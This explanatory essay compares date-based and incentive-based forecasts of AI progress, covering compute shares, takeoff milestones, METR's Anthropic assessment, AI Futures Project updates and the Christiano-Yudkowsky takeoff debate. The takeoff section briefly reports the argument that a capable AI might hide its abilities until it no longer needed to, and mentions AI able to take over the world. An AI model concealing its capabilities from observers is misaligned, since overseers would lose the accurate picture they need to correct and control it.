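# Forecasting AI Development from Developers' Incentives Instead of Fixed Timelines

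## Two ways to forecast AI: by date and by incentive

AI forecasters estimate how fast artificial intelligence will advance and what its developers will build and release. Most published forecasts give a date or a range of dates for a milestone, such as an AI that can do the work of a company's programmers. Some economists and policy researchers start instead with the companies and states that build AI, and ask what they want, what they can afford and what they expect their rivals to do.

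A date-based forecast is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated milestone. For example, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. The group had earlier described the usual inputs to such forecasts in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), including surveys of experts, AI companies' revenue growth, estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. The forecaster typically fits a curve to one of these series, judges which point on the curve corresponds to the milestone, and reads off the date. The spread of the distribution reflects uncertainty about both the curve and the point.

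An incentive-based forecast is derived from developers' goals, options, beliefs and constraints, and from their responses to one another. It draws on company accounts, supply contracts, ownership rules, public commitments and evidence about rivals. The result may be a date, but it may also be a level of spending, a decision to release a model, or a comparison of speeds under different rules. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three competing developers who take 18 months to cross a stretch of AI progress that would take them 69 months under a common rule serving their joint interest. Only the 69-month figure is derived from incentives, since Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project and fitted the strength of competition to match.

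Either approach can produce a conditional forecast, one that holds only if a stated condition is met. Lifland and colleagues make their date conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Developers and the governments that regulate them decide whether that condition is met.

### Compute, takeoff and the milestones

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Developers use compute in three ways. They run finished models for customers to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. They do capability research, in which they train stronger models and test better methods. They also do safety research, in which they try to make models less likely to cause harm, for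 instance by studying models' internal workings or testing their behaviour.

All three uses draw on the same chips, so compute used to serve customers is unavailable for research. The research share is the fraction of a developer's compute that goes into making more capable models. Outsiders can seldom observe it directly, though company accounts give some bounds. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) infers from the 2026 accounts of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that serving paying customers took at most 27 to 38 percent of the company's compute spending. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of that year.

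The research share matters more than the equivalent figure in most industries because AI models can do AI research. Takeoff is the stretch in which AI progress speeds up because AI does more and more of that research. Forecasters mark it out with milestones:

- An Automated Coder, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, is an AI for which the leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
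- A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The definitions of the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher depend on what a company would choose, so even a date-based forecast of them involves a small judgement about incentives.

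The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) gives a worked example in which developers working at full speed take a year and a half to get from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. In Gan's version of the example, AI reaches the halfway point on a capability scale after about 15 months and covers the other half in about three months. A developer that waits for clear signs of danger before slowing down may therefore have only weeks to decide.

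### The steps of an incentive-based forecast

To forecast AI by incentive, a forecaster identifies the actors, their options, their beliefs and their constraints, and estimates what each would gain or lose from the possible outcomes. The forecaster then works out the actors' likely choices and uses them to predict how fast AI will progress and how it will be deployed. Anthropic is a convenient example because in October 2026 it had to describe itself at length to prospective shareholders.

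Treating Anthropic as a single actor is too coarse for a forecast based on incentives, because different groups hold power over it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the co-founders own will cast 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Two forecasters could therefore read the same accounts and predict different behaviour if one assumes that the company maximises profit and the other gives weight to its stated purpose.

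A forecaster can look for evidence of a developer's options and beliefs in what it tells investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI carry out the research that produces its successors. On his reading, Anthropic believes that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also concludes that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will accept further restraint only if the whole industry does. This is one reader's interpretation of a document written to sell shares. Beliefs are generally the hardest input to establish, because developers have reasons to exaggerate both how close they are to a breakthrough and how dangerous their rivals would be with one.

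Constraints are easier to document. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to paying billions of dollars for compute, while its customers can leave at any time. A developer in that position cannot simply shrink, and it needs new products to sell regularly.

Together, these inputs suggest two predictions without dates. The first is that a developer will keep its research share high as long as its rivals are free to do the same, but might accept a limit that binds both it and its rivals. The second is that it will make frequent releases, because it must pay for compute whether or not customers stay.

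A developer's rivals are making the same calculation, so forecasters can't work out its choice in isolation. They look instead for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. Game-theoretic models of AI races formalise this search. In Gan's model, developers are pushed towards speed because each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the added hazard. Hazard here means the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

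The last step turns choices into progress, and it requires an account of how research works. Gan's models use the equation

speed of progress = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where K is the developer's total compute and x its research share, so that xK is the compute in capability research. The term φ(F) rises with the capability F of the AI that the developer already has, because better AI makes research more productive. The exponent ε measures how strongly research speed responds to compute. Gan sets it at one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed. Incentives determine x. They have no bearing on φ or ε, which are facts about technology, and an error in either will spoil the forecast however well the forecaster understands the developers.

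### Five choices that affect takeoff

Developers influence takeoff mainly through five choices: how much they spend in total, how much of their compute goes to capability research, how much of that research they let AI do, when they release models, and whether they pause.

How much developers spend determines how much compute they have. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026). Developers make such commitments years ahead, so much of the compute available in a given year depends on what they believed when they made them. Gan's models assume that compute doubles every six months. A fuller incentive-based forecast would also have to explain that growth, including whether lenders and shareholders will keep funding it.

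Changing the research share has less effect than one might expect. Gan calculates that a developer that halves its share, from 50 to 25 percent of compute, would finish takeoff in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is small because half the compute still gives about 71 percent of the speed, and because the slower developer owns more chips by the time it reaches the later stages of research. If compute did not grow, the same cut would add 7.5 months instead of 4.1. By the same logic, Gan shows that a developer starting a year late could follow the original schedule, month for month, using an eighth of its compute for research instead of half.

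Using AI in research is a separate choice, because a developer can have a powerful model and still limit how its researchers use it. Forecasters call the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a developer's staff "uplift". The AI Futures Project suggests that regulators could restrict AI research to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. It expects this rule to have the most effect late in takeoff, when models completed nine months apart are very different. Requiring developers to reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research would instead gain most of its extra time at lower capability levels.

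A developer may offer a model to the public or keep it for internal deployment, meaning use inside the company before or without public release. Public release brings in revenue, which pays for more compute, but it also lets rivals train their own models on the outputs. Internal deployment keeps the advantage private, and it can mislead outside forecasters, who mostly measure progress by the models they can test.

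Finally, a developer can pause capability research altogether. A pause is the extreme form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up, as opposed to racing at full speed. IFP, a US think tank, proposes that pacing begin when automated research crosses a defined risk threshold, with developers moving resources from the dangerous activities to serving users or to safety. Some work would continue even during a complete pause. The AI Futures Project notes that companies could stockpile data for later training and that human engineers would keep making existing models cheaper to run. Compute would presumably keep accumulating too, which would make progress faster once research resumed.

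### A toy example

A simple calculation shows how a developer's choice can get lost inside a date. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that a milestone needs 100 units of research, and that a single developer produces 5 units a month at full speed or 2.5 if it holds back. The milestone then arrives after 20 months or after 40. If a forecaster gives full speed a 70 percent chance, the mean arrival time is

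0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 26 months.

Neither case puts the arrival at month 26. For that to happen, the developer would have to run at full speed for 14 months and then hold back for 12, which nobody forecast. The median is no better as a summary, because it is 20 months and would still be 20 if the chance of full speed fell to 55 percent. A reader who needs to plan would learn more from the two conditional forecasts and the probability of each case.

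Reporting the whole distribution, as careful date-based forecasters do, solves part of this problem, but it does not show where the spread comes from. This matters because the same intervention can change two identical forecasts in different ways. The same forecast would result if the developer always ran at full speed but nobody knew how hard the milestone was, with a 70 percent chance that it needs 100 units and a 30 percent chance that it needs 200. The arrival times would again be 20 and 40 months, with the same probabilities and the same mean. If a government then forced the developer to hold back, the milestone would arrive at month 40 for certain in the original case, where the uncertainty was about the developer's choice. In the second case, where the uncertainty was about difficulty, it would arrive at month 40 or month 80, with a mean of 52.

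How much this matters depends on how uncertain the developer's choice is. If the chance of full speed were 95 percent, the mean would be 21 months, and a forecaster who ignored the developer's decision would be off by one month.

### The Lucas critique

Economists faced the same problem half a century ago. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that relationships fitted to past data can stop holding when people change the decision rules behind them. The standard example is the Phillips curve, the observation that inflation tended to be high when unemployment was low. This relationship held while workers and firms expected modest inflation. If a government relied on it and raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect higher inflation and set wages and prices accordingly, and the extra jobs would gradually disappear.

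The same objection applies to trends in AI. Revenue, compute and benchmark scores have risen steeply while developers raised ever more money and put much of their compute into capability research, so the trends reflect those decisions as well as the underlying technology. In the toy example, someone who watched the developer produce 5 units a month for ten months would predict the milestone for month 20. If the developer then held back, the milestone would arrive at month 30, although nothing about the research had changed. Progress could also outrun the old trend, because a developer has more reason to move compute from customer service to research as AI becomes more useful there.

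Models of incentives do not necessarily forecast better than fitted trends. Lucas showed how a fitted trend can fail, but not that any particular model of decision-making is correct. Estrella and Fuhrer, of the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Boston, compared models in which people look ahead and optimise with models fitted to past patterns. Some of the forward-looking models fitted the data less well and were less stable than the fitted models when monetary policy changed. Hurtado, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, examined a class of models whose "deep" parameters, such as people's preferences, should stay constant when policy changes, and found that most of the parameters drifted.

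Trends do not always break. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, examines why simple statistical relations often passed tests of stability even though US monetary policy changed over several decades. Its explanation is that the policy shifts were modest and the relations were not very sensitive to them. If the same holds for AI, extrapolation should work tolerably well while developers only adjust their budgets. It would be much less reliable across a move from open racing to an enforced pause, which has no precedent in the data.

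Incentive-based forecasts of AI have a problem similar to the drifting parameter. Gan's race model sets the strength of competition so that developers put half of their compute into capability research, so that share does not count as a successful prediction. If takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed share. Forecasters of AI also have only a handful of developers and a few years of data to check their models against, while macroeconomists have decades of data and several changes of policy.

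### Mixed forecasts

Most forecasts of AI mix the two approaches. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario based on trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback, with two endings, "race" and "slowdown". Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, which is a date-based forecast. But it describes one version of that year in which US policymakers have tightened controls on compute exports, and another in which they have not and Chinese companies have caught up.

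The two approaches borrow from each other. Gan's models of incentives take their milestones and their 18-month takeoff from the AI Futures Project, so any error in these carries over into the results. The AI Futures Project uses its own timelines model to study rules that developers might have to follow. In one exercise, companies that reach the Automated Coder must devote 70 percent of their compute to customers and 25 percent to published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. The modellers add another 5 percent for safety work that improves capabilities as a side effect, and recalculate when the later milestones arrive.

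## How date-based forecasts are made and how they have fared

Forecasters can estimate when an AI milestone will arrive by asking experts, extending a measured trend, or simulating the research process behind the trend. Their estimates depend heavily on how they define the milestone and what they assume developers will do before then.

### Expert surveys

The best-known survey of AI researchers shows how much forecasts depend on definitions. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of automating every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The change of wording moved the forecast by 69 years,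 even though occupations consist of tasks and the two dates should have been close.

The answers also shifted quickly. A year earlier, respondents to the same team's survey had given even odds of automating every task by 2060. Because these forecasts predate reasoning models and coding agents, they are now mainly of historical interest. The framing effect still matters because it suggests that people who know today's research well may have no settled view about when a distant milestone will be reached.

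### Extending a trend

For coding, forecasters have relied most on a series of measurements by METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do. METR timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded which tasks AI models could complete. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long human experts take to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. In early 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

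The forecast date is sensitive to the assumed growth rate. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revised data, put recent growth at about tenfold a year. Suppose a forecaster equates the milestone with a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, and the best model today manages one hour. The wait is then nearly six and a half years at the old rate and about three years and four months at the new one.

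Trends can also change speed. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. If these developments caused the acceleration, it is an example of the Lucas critique, because developers altered the trend by changing what they used compute for.

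The series can become less useful as models improve. In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model adds a feedback loop to the trend. It tracks effective compute, training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. More effective compute gives more capable AI, which speeds up coding and improves the choice of experiments. Software then improves faster, which raises effective compute further. The forecasters assign a probability distribution to each uncertain parameter and run many simulations. The resulting spread of arrival dates is the forecast.

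The date of the Automated Coder depends on how much effective compute it requires, which nobody can observe in advance. The forecasting model therefore estimates the requirement from a more familiar quantity, called an anchor. The original anchor was METR's time horizon. Lifland and colleagues list two serious weaknesses. First, it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo, for instance, cut his median estimate of the required horizon from three years to one year after seeing a single AI model, Claude Opus 4.6. Second, forecasters disagree about how far horizons will outpace a simple exponential as effective compute grows. In August 2026 the forecasters added revenue and coding uplift as alternative anchors.

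For the revenue anchor, the AI Futures Project fits a curve relating the Epoch index to the leading developer's annualised revenue. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The project extends the curve and guesses how much the developer would be earning when it reached the Automated Coder.

Revenue is easier to check than most measures of AI, but it also reflects business decisions. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that combined revenue at the frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Much of that apparent acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold. Forecasts anchored to revenue also leave out how much compute a company devotes to customers.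 If a developer moved chips from customers to research, the Automated Coder would come sooner, but revenue would fall and the forecast would shift in the wrong direction.

The forecasters give most weight to coding uplift. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means no help at all. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

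log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Assumption | Doublings | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 needed, not 20 | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, not 5 | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
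| Current uplift of 4, not 2 | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2, not 2 | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |

The threshold is the hardest number to know, but raising it by 60 percent adds less than four months to the forecast. Current uplift affects the forecast much more, although in principle it can be observed today. All the alternative values in the table come from evidence the forecasters considered. A METR study measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026.

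Others doubted the survey's figure. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if the figure were taken literally, Anthropic would be indifferent between its current position and having no AI help but technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. He considered that very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

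Kokotajlo replies that a constant bias would not much affect the measured growth. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong model lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues. But the bias may not have been constant. The lower figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the higher one is a geometric mean from a different survey, so some of the growth could come from differences in how Anthropic measured uplift.

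All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for each anchor and all three share one model of how research feeds back on itself. The forecasters acknowledge that their existing views may have biased their choice of parameters, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

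They also adjust the model's output by judgement. Lifland pushes his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60 percent. After such adjustments, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the milestone would come after October 2070.

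### The record so far

The AI Futures Project has often revised its dates, and one of the largest revisions had little to do with events. When it replaced the model behind *AI 2027* in December 2025, its forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mainly because the new model used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. A reader who saw only the new date might have concluded that AI had progressed more slowly than expected.

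The forecasts then moved earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This time they changed their forecasts mostly because of new evidence. Time horizons had grown faster than they expected, and sales of Anthropic's coding agent had reached an annualised $2.5 billion nine months after its release. By August, Kokotajlo's median was about two years earlier than at the start of the year.

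*AI 2027* allows a more direct test because it contains many dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored each metric by how fast it moved compared with the scenario, with 1 for the same pace and 0.5 for half the pace. Their first aggregate, in February 2026, was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised it to about 75 percent in July, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging.

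The predictions in the aggregate varied widely in accuracy. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Uplift in AI research was well behind the predicted pace, largely because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. By August they counted the public salience of AI as their biggest error, because the survey they used to measure it showed no increase. Progress in time horizons was either on pace or a third too slow, depending on which curve the grader uses, because the forecasters had published a graph with an error in it. They also counted some of the scenario's strategic predictions as misses, such as the prediction that the Chinese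 government would have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

A pace of 75 percent is not simply a miss, because Kokotajlo and colleagues expected events to run slower than the scenario more often than not. They have explained that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

Other forecasters overestimated some measures of AI progress and underestimated others. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey of forecasts for 2025 in which respondents expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached only 81 percent. The same respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. A forecaster would therefore have moved their dates later if they judged the pace of AI by that benchmark, but earlier if they judged it by revenue.

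These grades are possible only because the forecasters gave specific numbers and dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo can also turn the grade into a new forecast by slowing the scenario's timeline. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60 percent.

### The November 2026 update

The biggest surprise for the AI Futures Project came from METR's study of AI development at Anthropic. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, with access to internal benchmark scores, training data and interviews. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3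 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

The published measurement behind the estimate is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says that gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

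Readers cannot check much of the rest, because the forecasters' best evidence depended on what a competing company was willing to disclose. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models, and not the unreleased ones, could have seen a steady trend with one unusual jump.

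Lifland and colleagues responded within a week. They converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, roughly the result if AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, implied less than a 4 percent chance of an AI-driven acceleration that large by November 2026. The estimated acceleration was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the same forecasters had judged too fast in August.

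A 1.7-fold acceleration in overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning for a doubling. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better software. If each normally contributes half the growth, and training compute stays on trend, software must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If software contributes two-thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

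Better software needs both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on trend, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by a factor of 4 to 9 to make software progress two to three times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate of current uplift to about 10. Anthropic's staff had informally reported an uplift of about 12.

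Lifland and colleagues then re-estimated when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, using several methods:

| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth of uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
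| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold figure | February 2027 |

The February date comes from discarding every simulation that conflicts with METR's estimate. Few of the original runs reached 1.7 by November, so the result relies on parameter combinations that the forecasters considered unlikely in August, and it treats the 1.7 as certain. When the forecasters also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later because the remaining runs grew less steeply.

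All the authors concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) thinks they moved too far. METR studied the automation of AI research, so its findings have little bearing on whether a Superhuman AI Researcher would soon lead to AI that outperforms experts in every field. That step may require data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect.

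Tadepalli also doubts that AI's help to researchers explains most of the acceleration. METR found that faster growth in training compute was not a large part of the cause, but did not rule out growth in compute for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI's help to researchers stays the same. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers have become more productive should want to give them more compute, so it would be odd if Anthropic had not done so. This argument from incentives affects the extrapolation because AI's help may keep compounding, whereas a developer has a limited amount of compute to move into experiments.

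His other evidence is an OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would have given up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent. The comparison understates the total effect of AI because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and OpenAI's researchers may gain less than Anthropic's, but 1.3 is still far below an uplift of 12.

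The evidence that Anthropic sped up is fairly strong, but the evidence for how much AI contributed is considerably weaker. If the true overall factor were 1.4 and AI accounted for half the increase, the AI-driven factor would be 1.2, within the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Greenblatt had expected for the year. The case for the larger number rests mostly on METR's judgement of material that outsiders cannot see. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He also argues that forecasters should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since the companies had been describing this pace all along.

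### "As fast as is technically feasible"

Before August 2026, it was unclear what the AI Futures Project's dates assumed about developers. Its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical delays such as regulation, but the project admitted that its forecasters had not thought much about the question and that some had explicitly assumed no such delays. Two of its published medians could therefore differ because one author expected governments to intervene and the other did not account for intervention.

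The forecasters decided that from then on they would describe what happens if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". They considered this more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. There is a good case for this approach, because people who disagree about politics can still use the same technical forecast, and someone deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what would happen without a slowdown.

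The cost is that the published date is no longer a forecast of when the milestone will arrive. To get one, a reader must add the probability of a slowdown and its effect. Take 50 percent, the middle of the November range for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Suppose that there is a 30 percent chance of a substantial slowdown, which would cut the probability to 10 percent. The unconditional probability is then

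0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38.

Neither the 30 percent nor the 10 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Model. The condition also makes the forecast harder to score, because if developers slow down and the milestone does not arrive by 2028, nobody will know whether the forecast was right.

The condition that developers go as fast as is feasible also depends partly on their incentives. Every developer uses some of its compute for customers and safety research, so none goes as fast as it could, and the trends that anchor the model reflect those choices. How much compute developers give to research as AI becomes better at it, and whether any of them would hold back while rivals continued, depend on what they stand to gain.

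## Arguments from profit about whether takeoff will be gradual or sudden

Developers' incentives may affect whether takeoff is gradual or sudden, as well as when it happens. In a gradual takeoff, increasingly powerful AI would disrupt the economy for years before the most powerful systems arrived, whereas in a sudden one the world would look fairly normal until shortly before then. Several writers have tried to work out which is more likely from what investors would fund and customers would buy.

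### Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the best-known argument in 2018. It has four steps:

1. A slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so it will be possible sooner.
2. The slightly worse version would already be very valuable, with nearly as large an effect on economic growth and military strength.
3. Investors and developers will see that value coming, so someone will build and sell the worse version as soon as it is possible.
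4. The same reasoning applies to the version before that one, and so on back to the present.

If all this is right, weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time extremely powerful AI arrives. Christiano gave the example of a company that can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have raised half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the economy, and would have made enormous profits in those six months. A sudden takeoff would require everyone to miss that opportunity.

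Christiano also proposed a test, under which takeoff is gradual, or "slow", if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Even the slow case would require growth averaging about 19 percent a year over those four years, compared with roughly 3 percent today, which doubles output about every 25 years. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the later debate, Scott Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

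### Yudkowsky's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that AI could become overwhelmingly powerful within a very short time, disputed nearly every step of Christiano's argument in a series of online conversations in 2021.

He first denied that a slightly worse version must be valuable. A precursor with 95 percent of the technology may have far less than 10 percent of the effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency used most of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they have not come a tenth of the way to building a spaceship. If AI is similar, the worse version will earn little, so nobody will have a reason to invest in it.

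Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, so a few small changes could greatly improve their ability to do it. AI companies, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful. Alexander compares the chimpanzees to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would soar when it opened one, but only because management had overlooked an obvious way to make money.

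On investment, Yudkowsky replied that inventors often succeed where few others are trying. The Wright brothers' spending was a tiny part of all spending on transport, and DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, with a small team while other companies were spending billions on other kinds of software. Even if trillions of dollars went into AI, the decisive prototype could therefore come from a project that received little of that money.

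Christiano used AlphaGo to explain why jumps become rarer as investment grows. Go programs improved by roughly one "stone", a unit of playing strength, a year from 1980 to 2015, with very little funding. Then a large company tried, and Christiano conceded that AlphaGo's successor was perhaps ten years ahead of the trend. But once many well-funded groups are working on a problem, he argued, they quickly make the easy improvements, and each new idea adds less. New approaches also usually start out worse than old ones and attract investment before overtaking them. He therefore expected few jumps in AI, which he thought would be a crowded field by the time it mattered. Nuclear weapons were the hardest case for his view, but they still took years of work by a country responsible for about a third of the world's munitions spending.

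The weakness of this answer is that it depends on how one defines a field. AI as a whole is crowded, but a particular training method may have only five people working on it. If that method produced a leap, a defender of the rule could say afterwards that the method was its own field and had not been crowded. The rule can be tested only if its defenders name the field in advance, as Christiano did when he offered to forecast AI revenue and benchmark scores.

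### Problems with measuring takeoff by output

Yudkowsky also objected that economic output could stay flat while AI advanced. Governments can take years to approve a self-driving car, and he thought AI might destroy the world before ordinary people could buy one. Alexander explains that a sufficiently capable AI might also hide its abilities until it no longer needed to. Progress that was gradual in the laboratory could then look sudden to everyone else.

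The test can fail even without regulators or deceptive machines. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a larger part driven by everything else. If the AI part grows much faster than the rest, it hardly affects total output until shortly before it dominates the economy.

A takeoff can fail the test even if AI's output grows smoothly. Suppose AI's output triples every year while the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent. The first four-year doubling then starts 4.2 years before the first one-year doubling, so it finishes just before the one-year doubling begins, and the takeoff counts as gradual. If AI's output quadruples every year, the gap shrinks to 3.6 years, so the one-year doubling begins before the four-year doubling is complete, and the takeoff counts as sudden. Neither result depends on AI's initial share of the economy, as long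 as that share is small.

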